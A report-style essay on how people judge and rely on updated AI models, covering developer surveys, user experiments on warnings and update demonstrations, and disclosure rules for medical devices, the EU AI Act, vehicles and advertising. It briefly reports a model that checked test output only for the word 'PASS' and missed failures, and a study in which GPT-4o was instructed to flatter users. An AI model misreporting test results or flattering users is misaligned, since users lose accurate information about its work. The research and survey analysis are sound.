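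Users began complaining about Opus 5 within a week of its release on July 24. They said that it buried answers in explanation, rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug, and created more checking than it saved. The answers may still have been correct, but if a correct repair takes an hour to review, a programmer who does it by hand isn't under-relying on the AI. In the earlier coding example, more time spent checking would have had the same effect as lower accuracy.

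Maier's main argument is that customers can't check a vendor's claim of improvement, because the vendor measures both the old version and the new one. This is too strong for public benchmarks, which independent testers such as Artificial Analysis also run. But it is fair to say that customers can't check the results of tests only the vendor can run, or whether they get the same quality as the testers did.

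Fable 5.1 also drew complaints at its release. *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), from the blog The AI Downside, collected reactions from the discussion site Hacker News on September 1 and 2, the day of the release and the day after. Posters objected to tighter limits, to a launch price cut that had left them paying more in practice, and to the loss of a view of the model's reasoning. One user complained about accuracy, saying that an Opus model had searched test results for the word "PASS" and missed the tests that failed. The blog exists to document AI's drawbacks, so it is a poor guide to the balance of opinion, though it mentions that other users defended the releases. Two days is also far too short to learn whether a model makes fewer mistakes.

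### Did developers lose trust as models improved?

Surveys reach people who would never post a complaint. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs a large one every year. Two consecutive surveys asked, in the same words, how much people trusted the accuracy of the output of AI tools they used in developing software. The share who trusted it fell from 43% in the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) to 33% in the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), while the share who distrusted it rose from 30% to 46%.

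Stack Overflow seems to have put this question to different groups in 2024 and 2025, so the apparent sharp loss of trust during a year of rapid progress may partly reflect who was asked. In 2024, 37,302 people answered it, almost exactly the number who said they were using AI tools. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, almost as many as answered the question about whether they used AI at all. About 21.5% of the people who answered that usage question were not users.

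A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI. Taking them out gives the figures in the last column:

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 without non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43.0% | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Neither | 26.6% | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| Distrust | 30.4% | 45.7% | 30.8% |

Users' trust hardly changed on that assumption, but the assumption is extreme, since some non-users must trust AI or have no opinion. If 10% of non-users trusted it, trust among users would have fallen to about 39%, a drop less than half as large as the published one.

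The survey's other well-known decline, in favourable views of AI tools, has the same weakness. The share fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, but the 2024 question seems to have gone only to people who used AI or planned to. If all the favourable answers in 2025 came from that group, 71% of the group was favourable. Among people who gave an opinion on how well AI handles complex tasks, 36% called it good or very good in both years, though the share who called it bad rose from 43% to 48%.

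Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) offers another explanation for part of the fall in trust, which is that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral answer. But 27% of respondents had already chosen "Neither trust nor distrust" the year before. The 2025 survey ran from May 29 to June 23 (ADTmag, 2026), so it can't reflect the reaction to GPT-5 in August.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) then reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. That comparison is worth very little, because both the question and the answers had changed. The 14,304 people who answered chose among these statements:

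| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines the four answers that express some trust, so it includes people who trust AI's output only when they can easily check it. Many of them could have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and not changed their minds since. The new question is more useful by itself, because it covers which tasks people trust AI with.

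Respondents also choose to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Programmers who now ask an AI their questions may visit the site less and be missing from the results.

### What people hand over

Use has grown much more clearly than trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of developers used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, compared with 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports a separate survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI wrote 56% of their code, up from 28% a year earlier.

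Developers also seem to be giving AI a wider range of work. The 2024 figures below come from Stack Overflow's survey of that year. For 2026, the first three come from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) and the last from Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026):

| Task | Used AI for it, 2024 | Used AI for it, 2026 |
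|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 57% | 64% |
| Testing code | 27% | 58% |
| Learning about a codebase | 31% | 50% |
| Deploying or running live systems | 5% | 20% |

Stack Overflow worded the tasks differently in the two years, so small changes aren't meaningful. The share using AI to write code appears to have fallen from 82% to 69%, probably because the newer question covers only code "in familiar areas". The rise in testing is so large that it is harder to explain by wording. But these figures can't show that news of better models caused the change. Over the same two years, vendors turned chatbots into agents that can run tests themselves, and many employers told their staff to use them.

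People who use AI more also trust it more. In a survey reported by Stack Overflow (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Frequent use may build trust, or people who distrust AI may use it less.

Complaints are a poor guide to what most users do. Among developers who used AI agents or assistants, 41% used Claude Code in 2025, 55% in April 2026, when anger about its quality peaked, and 66% in the survey published that October. The three samples differ, and some of the new users may have replaced people who left in disgust, but the product gained users overall despite the complaints. Most of those users still kept it away from high-risk work, since only one developer in five used AI to deploy or run live systems.

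## Which ways of describing an update help people rely on it well?

The description of an AI model can by itself make people more willing to follow it. In an experiment reported in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025), people used software that gives feedback on job interviews. Some read that it ran on a basic AI model, and others that it ran on a more advanced one. The second group reported agreeing more with the software's output and being more willing to use it, although only the description differed.

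A good description of an update should lead people to accept more of the new version's right answers without accepting more of its wrong ones. Researchers have tested several kinds of description and warning that might do this. Only one of the experiments below used an AI that changed between versions, and the rest used a single model.

### Showing the old and new versions side by side

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to train a simple game-playing agent and judge each new version. The agent moved around a grid, gaining points for collecting blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and every step.

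Participants watched the agent play and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The software then searched a small set of ready-made agents for the one that best matched the corrections, and presented it as the update. Each person went through five of these rounds. The analysis covered 280 people in four groups:

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the agent had changed |
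| Same board | 62 | Both versions playing on the board the person had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions playing on one of 18 boards, picked at random |
| Most different board | 73 | Both versions playing on the board where their scores differed most |

People who saw a demonstration were reminded that updates can make an agent worse as well as better, then chose which version to keep. People who received only a notice had to continue with the new version.

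Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the person kept the version with the higher average score across all 18 boards. By this measure, people who saw the most different board chose correctly more often than any other group. The notice-only group was "correct" 65% of the time, but that is just the share of its updates that were improvements.

The kind of demonstration mattered most when the update had made the agent worse. In these cases, people who saw the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board. The difference is large, but it comes from a small number of choices (the published test result fits 56 correct out of 77 and 29 out of 69), and some people made more than one of them. When the update was an improvement, the two groups did almost equally well, so seeing the most different board helped people reject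 bad updates without making them reject good ones.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the 42% to people's tendency to assume that their feedback always helps. But the demonstration probably misled some of them too. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates raised the agent's score on the board the person had corrected, while only 65% raised its average score, so some updates that looked good on the familiar board were worse overall. The same-board group judged that board well but wrongly expected gains there to carry over to other boards. When an update was an improvement, they picked the better version for that board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the most different board.

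The experiment can't show how strongly people assume an update is an improvement when they see only a notice, because the notice-only group never made a judgment.

At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent would play a final round for a bonus that depended on the score. People who had seen the most different boards chose the agent most often, but only the difference from the random-board group was significant. The differences from the same-board and notice-only groups narrowly missed significance, even with a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach.

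Who let the agent play is a better sign of appropriate reliance. In the group that saw the most different boards, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference. The group that saw the most different boards also had better final agents, averaging 9.77 points across the boards, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the notice-only group. The comparison with the random-board group is fairer because people in the notice-only group had to keep every bad update.

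People's satisfaction would have been a poor guide for choosing a demonstration. They rated the demonstrations about equally overall, and those who saw the same board felt most strongly that they understood how their feedback had changed the agent.

### From a game board to a general-purpose model

Two ideas from this experiment could apply to language models. People can judge a change better when they see both versions attempt the same task, and they learn more from cases where the versions behave differently than from cases where they behave alike. A vendor with thousands of test questions could look automatically for cases where the versions differ.

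Choosing the case with the biggest difference is riskier for a model with many uses. Suppose a new version gains one point on 17 of 18 boards and loses six on the other. Its average score rises by about 0.6 points, but the board with the biggest change shows it doing much worse. If the signs are reversed, the same method makes a harmful update look good. The method works when the largest change is in the same direction as the average change, which is less likely when one model writes code, gives tax advice and summarises research.

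With GPT-6 Astra, for example, a demonstration chosen for maximum contrast would show a scientific research task and leave out the life sciences, where the model barely improved. Demonstrating each kind of task separately would avoid that problem but give users more to read.

Solomon and colleagues' participants could also see which version had played better because they knew what each ball was worth. Someone who can't check tax advice learns little from seeing two answers side by side unless they're told which one is right. A single pair of answers may also differ partly by chance.

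The researchers also chose the demonstrations by a fixed rule and had no stake in which version people kept. A vendor has a reason to pick contrasts that favour its new model, and the demonstrations in release posts usually favour the new model. Nobody has tested whether people discount examples chosen by a vendor.

### Warnings about the model

A warning takes less work to provide than a demonstration. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict in their own life. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as justified.

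Some participants saw no label. Others saw one of three banners above the conversation. The first said that the chatbot was AI. The second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The third gave the same warning and added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how much they thought they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

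Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. Both warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's performance very little, by 0.11 standard deviations. About 53% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had read a warning would trust the chatbot less than one who had seen no label. Neither warning significantly changed people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

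Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an AI but not how much it influences them. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it sounds. The two warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. Only the effect on trust was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. The results also don't rule out an effect on belief as large as 0.15, the smallest that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The longest warning was clearly ineffective at changing people's willingness to repair the relationship.

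The chatbot flattered everyone, so the experiment can't show whether a warning also makes people ignore good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photos of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and then answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers.

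One group saw the model's advice alone, a second saw it with a disclaimer, a third saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted, and a fourth got hints that led towards the model's answer without stating it. All three kinds of help reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people follow the AI less in general, so they also rejected more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law school questions.

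In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. Someone who has read a disclaimer and still decides wrongly may therefore see no reason to check again.

The disclaimer had a clearer effect on behaviour than the warnings about flattery, possibly because people could act on it. Someone who doubts an answer to a reasoning question can reread the question, but someone who learns that a chatbot flatters people still has to decide whether they treated a friend badly, just after the chatbot has given them reasons to think they didn't. A warning about a new model version may likewise help users more with code, which they can test by running it, than with tax advice.

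### Explaining what a model can't do

More detail about a model's limits doesn't necessarily help. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 skin marks, along with an AI's estimate of how likely each was to be melanoma, a serious skin cancer. The AI also gave a score for how reliable its estimate was and a map of the areas that had influenced it.

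Before starting, one group saw no examples of the AI's work. A second saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction. For every skin mark, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured calibration by how far these ratings were from the AI's actual performance.

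Participants in the fifth group understood that the AI had limits, but this did little to improve their calibration. Their calibration differed significantly from that of people who had seen no examples in only three of six comparisons for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. It did not differ significantly from the fourth group's, which is the fairest test of the warning about altered photos because both groups saw the same kinds of example. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples also made no difference.

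Ventura and colleagues found that the set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductory information added only about 3%. They conclude that experience with an AI matters more than what people read beforehand. But much of the effect of the cases could appear even if nobody learned anything from them. If everyone always rated their trust in the AI at 70%, people whose cases it got 70% right would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose cases it got 50% right would be 20 points off. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which fits this explanation.

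Participants' calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because they never learned which predictions were right. They also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment measured trust rather than reliance.

### Accuracy figures for each kind of case

Users who know how accurate a model is on each kind of task can decide which tasks to give it. Biswas and colleagues recommend this task-by-task feedback but didn't test it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested something similar in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Their 225 participants either spotted fake hotel reviews, sorted satellite photos or identified birds.

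Each person judged 30 cases. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw the answers of a simulated AI, and a third saw the same answers and a note on the kinds of case where the AI did badly. Both groups that saw the AI's answers read that it was 90% accurate, but it got 95% of 20 ordinary cases right, 40% of five cases of one difficult kind and 20% of five cases of another. For example, a note on a hotel review might give the AI's accuracy on reviews like that one as 20%.

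The notes clearly worked for one pair of woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers over-relied on them, identifying these birds less accurately than people working alone. People who also saw the note did as well as those working alone. Each of the three tasks had two difficult kinds of case, and the notes had no significant effect on the other five.

Cabrera and colleagues report that the notes raised overall accuracy for hotel reviews and birds. However, accuracy differed significantly only between people who had both the AI and the notes and people who had no AI. People who had the AI without notes scored in between, and did not differ significantly from either group. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

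The hotel reviews show that even an exact figure can be hard to use. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answers on both difficult kinds of review and followed it on the rest would get 26 of the 30 right. Yet people who saw the notes did no better on the difficult reviews than people who didn't. They probably knew to doubt the AI but didn't know what to answer instead.

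Even for the birds, the notes did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how willing they were to use it again.

The figures also appeared beside the cases they described, whereas readers of a release post have to remember the figures and recognise when they apply. Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving users new descriptions whenever a model changes, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) proposes "update cards" that list changes in a model's performance and limitations. Neither paper tested its proposal on an update.

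Users also need to be able to tell which category a case belongs to before they know the answer. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people a card showing how accurately an AI found traffic lights in blurred road photos. The card listed 86% accuracy for photos with no traffic lights and 62% for photos with one to four. People had to decide whether each photo contained a traffic light, so they couldn't tell which figure applied without first answering the question. The card's figure for daytime or overcast photos, 75%, was easier to apply. Similarly, users can recognise "tax questions" but may not recognise "questions with a misleading premise".

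### Teaching people where a model fails

Mozannar and colleagues tested the effect of adding a short course to the card. Everyone who used the AI got the card, so the experiment doesn't show whether the card itself helped. In each lesson, people judged an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then saw a rule about when to rely on the AI for similar cases, with more examples. The researchers found the rules using software that looked for kinds of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little.

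On the road photos, people who took the course judged 82.6% correctly with the AI's help, compared with 77.2% for untrained people and 79.0% for the AI alone. Trained people also used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%. Since accuracy rose as well, the course probably reduced under-reliance, but the researchers don't report results separately for right and wrong AI answers.

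The training course had no effect when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Trained people got 74.4% right and untrained people 75.0%. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than people working alone, and that its explanations often showed when its answers were uncertain. People who saw a recommendation next to each question but did not take the course got 69.8% right. The recommendations may have done harm, though the drop was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

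Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, thought the measure was partly to blame, because people who have learned that an AI is bad at a subject may still use its answer if they have no better one. The researchers therefore asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions, taught them the weaknesses that Mozannar and colleagues' software had found, and asked again about the same questions.

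After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting where the AI would fail. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the same questions twice. The researchers chose doctoral students in language technology and their friends as participants after most people in an online trial had misunderstood the task.

The lesson made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. These figures are rough because the 20 questions were spread over 14 subjects. Stringham and colleagues found that people had applied some of the lessons to questions they didn't fit. Here, a description of weaknesses caused the same carry-over that makes an announcement misleading.

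Training people to recognise a model's weaknesses may also become less useful as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for school maths skills where a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the later and more accurate GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A person who learned that one weakness perfectly would still not know where to expect almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors.

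### Help that depends on the user's trust

Software can adjust what it tells each person according to how much they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this in further experiments with lay people and doctors. When a person's trust was below 5 out of 10, the AI explained why its next answer was likely to be right. When trust was above 8, it explained why the answer might be wrong.

People with low trust in the AI rejected fewer correct answers when they saw explanations supporting the answer, and people with high trust accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw reasons to doubt it. People who got the help that suited their level of trust made fewer of these mistakes in total. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, people with low trust rejected 44.4% of its correct answers with this help and 65.1% without it. People with high trust accepted 42.4% of its wrong answers with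 the help and 56.4% without it.

The timing of explanations seems to matter. When the AI explained every answer regardless of the user's trust, the benefits were smaller, and doctors' diagnoses became less accurate. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced their mistakes. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

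These comparisons are less reliable than ordinary comparisons between random groups. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to groups at random but then compared only the moments when trust was low or high, and the help could have changed who reached those levels of trust and on which problems. This is less likely to explain the whole effect because accuracy also improved across all the problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

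The method responds to high trust even when that trust is justified, so someone who correctly gives an excellent new version a trust rating of 9 out of 10 would keep seeing reasons to doubt it. After an update, the old ratings would describe the previous version, and the software would have to ask for new ones. Few users would rate a chatbot after every answer, and their behaviour is a poor substitute for ratings.

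### What the help costs in time

Most of these experiments tell us more about people's decisions than about the time the help took:

| Help | Accepting wrong answers | Rejecting right answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions on the most different board | Fewer harmful updates accepted than with the same board | Little difference on helpful updates | About 25 minutes for the whole experiment |
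| Warning about flattery | No clear change in the AI's influence | Not measured | A sentence or two to read |
| Disclaimer on advice | Less often | More often, except on law school questions | A short text to read |
| Hints instead of answers | Less often | More often | Significantly longer per question |
| Introduction to a model's limitations | Not measured | Not measured | About 34 minutes for the whole experiment |
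| Accuracy for each kind of case | Less often for one kind in six | No clear change | Times varied too much to compare |
| Course on road photos | Not reported separately | Probably less often | 5.9 seconds per photo afterwards, against 7.8 without the course |
| Explanations that depend on trust | Less often when trust is high | Less often when trust is low | A wait of 15 seconds with supporting explanations |

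A short wait can easily be worth it when mistakes waste a lot of time. In the tax example, a wrong answer wastes an hour, so a ten-second wait makes up for the delay if it prevents one extra error in every 360 answers. The wait would be much harder to justify for a quick question whose answer hardly matters.

A user needs to ask more questions to recover the time spent on a course, and an update can make the course out of date. Suppose a course took 75 minutes, the longest anyone spent on Stringham and colleagues' experiment, and improved a user's decisions on tax questions by 5.4 percentage points, as the road-photo course did. It would save just over three minutes per question on average, so the user would recover the time after 24 questions. At two questions a week, that would take 12 weeks, and GPT-6 Astra had a successor in less than 11.

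## What must vendors disclose, and what would a good update notice say?

None of the four sets of rules below requires the vendor of a general chatbot to tell ordinary users what an update has made better or worse. Makers of medical devices and cars have stricter duties, and some of those would suit AI models too.

| Rules | Who must comply | Who learns about the change | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
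| US guidance on AI medical devices | Manufacturers with an approved plan for changes; the guidance itself isn't binding | Users of the device | Outside, unless sold as a medical device |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Organisations that use the system | Outside, unless intended for a high-risk use |
| UN rules on vehicle software | Vehicle manufacturers, in countries that apply the rules | Vehicle users | Outside |
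| US law on deceptive advertising | Almost any company that advertises | Nobody; the law limits what companies can claim | Covered |

### Medical devices that change after approval

In the US, a manufacturer usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. A company that expects to retrain its AI can instead ask FDA to approve a plan for the changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the company can then make the listed updates without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The guidance is nonbinding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can break the law.

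FDA's current guidance, from August 2025, still covers how users should learn about updates. In the previous version, from December 2024, FDA recommended warning users that updates may change a device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what it changed, how well the device now performs and what data it used. It should also tell users about any differences in performance and any known problems the update addressed.

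The FDA advised manufacturers not to describe changes that users don't have yet, because this could mislead them. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o would have fallen short of that standard, since many users read about features some time before they could use them.

Manufacturers should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original can reveal a slow decline. If five updates in a row each lower accuracy by two points, no single drop looks serious, but the device ends up ten points less accurate.

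One of the FDA's examples is hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects instability about as well as the original. After retraining, the manufacturer discovers that the software can predict instability before it begins. The plan included no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before it can advertise this ability. A similar rule for chatbots would stop a vendor from using a coding score to support a claim that its model is better at tax questions.

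The FDA also listed questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether users can refuse an update, whether the manufacturer can restore the old version, and whether users would learn if the new version gives a meaningfully different result for an earlier patient. Chatbot users face the same problem when an updated model would give different tax advice from the advice they acted on last month.

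The guidance applies only to software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Whether software meets that definition depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it to do, so a general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because a doctor consults it.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main disclosure duties on providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them. These systems include AI for certain uses in employment, education and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The provider must give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system. For a hiring tool, the instructions go to the employer, not to the applicants the tool ranks. Article 13, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, requires "concise, complete,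 correct and clear information", including the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. The instructions must also cover any changes to the system or its performance that the provider planned when it first assessed the system.

The EU AI Act requires providers to assess a high-risk system again after a "substantial modification". It defines this as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules, or a change to the purpose for which the provider assessed it. An update could make a system much more accurate without meeting that definition.

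These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that listed systems sold before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that replaces its model every few months could lose this exemption quickly if a new model counts as a substantial modification.

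Whether the EU AI Act treats a general chatbot as high-risk depends on the provider's intended purpose, so it isn't enough that an employer could use it to rank applicants. The Act's definition of intended purpose, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes uses stated in "promotional or sales materials". A release post that recommends a model for screening job applicants could therefore help bring it under the high-risk rules.

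Chatbot vendors must already make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Slovenian regulator's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (AKOS) confirms that the amendments didn't postpone this duty. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, telling people that a chatbot was AI had no measurable effect on them. Vendors of general-purpose models must also keep companies that build products on those models informed about the models' capabilities and limitations, but people who use the vendor's own app have no right to that information.

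The amendments also make the European Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most products that a vendor builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the Office can demand information and inspect the vendor's premises. It could therefore learn much more about an update than users can.

### Software updates in vehicles

Manufacturers can now change how a car works by sending it new software. *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) covers these updates. The EU has added it to its requirements for approving new vehicles, according to a later regulation on EUR-Lex. The US has no comparable approval system (Zastrow, 2021, *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*).

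Before a wireless update, the manufacturer must be able to tell the vehicle user its purpose, how it changes the vehicle's functions, how long it will take, what won't work in the meantime and how to install it safely. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what changed, including in the manual.

The list includes changed functions but not performance figures. A manufacturer could apparently tell drivers that it had changed the automatic braking without telling them how often the new version brakes for no reason. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the legal text, includes the manufacturer's employees and authorised technicians in its definition of "vehicle user", so on a literal reading the information might never reach the driver.

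The manufacturer must also make sure the vehicle can return to its old software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway. This requirement does not protect drivers who just preferred the old version. These details come from the original regulation, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2025/142* (2025) refers to a newer series of amendments.

ISO's specification *Human machine interface (HMI) for over the air (OTA) software updates* comes closer to what AI users need. It notes that drivers benefit from knowing whether an update affects the quality of a feature.

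Before releasing an update, a vehicle manufacturer has to record which systems the update may affect. This is easier for a car, where braking and navigation are separate systems, than for a language model, where the same training can change answers to both coding and tax questions.

### Claims that need evidence

US advertising law covers chatbots. Companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that lack one. In 2025, it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing that found the tool was 53% accurate on general writing, barely better than chance. According to the complaint, Workado had promoted the tool for many kinds of text, although its model was developed to classify academic writing.

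Workado settled the case and agreed not to make accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The company had presented a tool built for one kind of material as accurate on others, which created a false impression much like the mistake in the coding and tax example.

A specific figure is much easier to challenge legally than a phrase such as "most intelligent", because courts often treat vague praise as a boast that no reasonable customer would take as fact. The law doesn't generally require a vendor to publish every weakness, though leaving out an important fact can make a claim deceptive. A vendor can therefore report a true gain in coding without mentioning how the model handles tax questions, as long as the post doesn't imply a broader improvement.

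### What vendors publish now

The release documents for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 include benchmark tables that compare each model with its predecessor, which is more than UN Regulation 156 requires of a vehicle manufacturer. Anthropic also advises users on which model suits which work, but not on which of their tasks the new version does better than the old one.

Total scores can't show regressions like those Xu and Wu found, because corrected errors offset new ones in the total. But a vendor has to mark every answer to calculate a total, so it could also publish the number of answers that went from right to wrong.

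If a table of scores leaves out a task, such as tax, the reader also can't tell whether the vendor never tested it or chose not to publish the result.

Vendors' longer technical reports, often called system cards, can show smaller improvements than the announcement, as GPT-5's did for false statements. Few customers are likely to read both.

Vendors differ in whether they keep old versions running. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only after complaints, while Anthropic still runs two older models to answer the questions that Fable 5.2's safeguards redirect. Vendors can clearly run old and new models side by side, but doing so uses computing capacity that could go to the new one.

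Designers have had general advice on this since at least 2019, when Amershi, Weld and colleagues published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. Their 18 guidelines include making clear how well a system can do what it does, limiting disruptive changes, and notifying users when a system adds or updates capabilities. The guideline on notices doesn't mention capabilities that get worse. The researchers asked 49 designers to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 products. This tested whether the advice was clear and relevant, but not whether notices help people rely on AI appropriately.

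### A notice for the coding and tax example

Suppose the vendor in the earlier example gave both versions the same 2,000 coding jobs and 2,000 tax questions. Accuracy rose from 80% to 92% on coding and stayed at 70% on tax. On coding, version 2 corrected 300 errors and made 60 new ones. Forty-five of the new errors came from the 100 jobs that involved changing a database, where accuracy fell from 85% to 50%. On tax, version 2 corrected 120 errors and made 120 new ones.

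A notice based on these invented results could read like this:

| Part of the notice | Wording | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| What improved | "Version 2 got 92% of our coding jobs right. Version 1 got 80%." | Evidence: accuracy figures affected how often people followed a model in experiments by Yin and colleagues |
| What did not | "Tax answers are no more accurate overall. Both versions got 70% right, but not always on the same questions." | Evidence that people carry expectations between tasks, from Biswas and colleagues; judgment that this sentence would stop them |
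| What got worse | "Version 2 is worse at changing databases. It got 50% of these jobs right, down from 85%." | Evidence that new errors catch people out, from Bansal and colleagues; judgment that naming them helps |
| What we did not test | "We tested questions about personal tax in the US. We did not test business tax or other countries' taxes." | Judgment |
| What to recheck | "Try five database jobs that version 1 got right before you give version 2 new ones." | Calculation from the vendor's results |
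| Settings and old version | "We tested the default setting. You can use version 1 until March 1." | Judgment, partly based on users' complaints about losing GPT-4o |

The warning about databases would save the most time. In the earlier example, accepting code was worthwhile only if the user expected it to be more than 90% accurate, so someone who sees only the 92% figure will accept every coding job. If five jobs in every 100 involve databases, as in the vendor's test, two or three will be wrong and take about two and a half hours altogether to fix. Doing all five by hand would take half an hour, so the warning saves about two hours.

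The warning also makes rechecking much easier. Version 2 fails 45 of the 85 database jobs that version 1 got right, so a user who tries five of those jobs has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure. Without the warning, the user would have to choose from all the coding jobs that version 1 got right, and would need to try about 100 for the same chance.

The tax line includes both the overall result and a warning that individual answers have changed. Version 2 changed the result on 240 of the 2,000 questions, either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A notice that described tax performance only as "unchanged" would hide this from a user who had learned which tax answers to trust.

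The line on untested tasks has the least research behind it. Stringham and colleagues found that people can apply a lesson about an AI's weaknesses to the wrong questions, and readers could misapply this line too. Naming recognisable categories, such as business tax, should reduce that risk.

### The vendor's side

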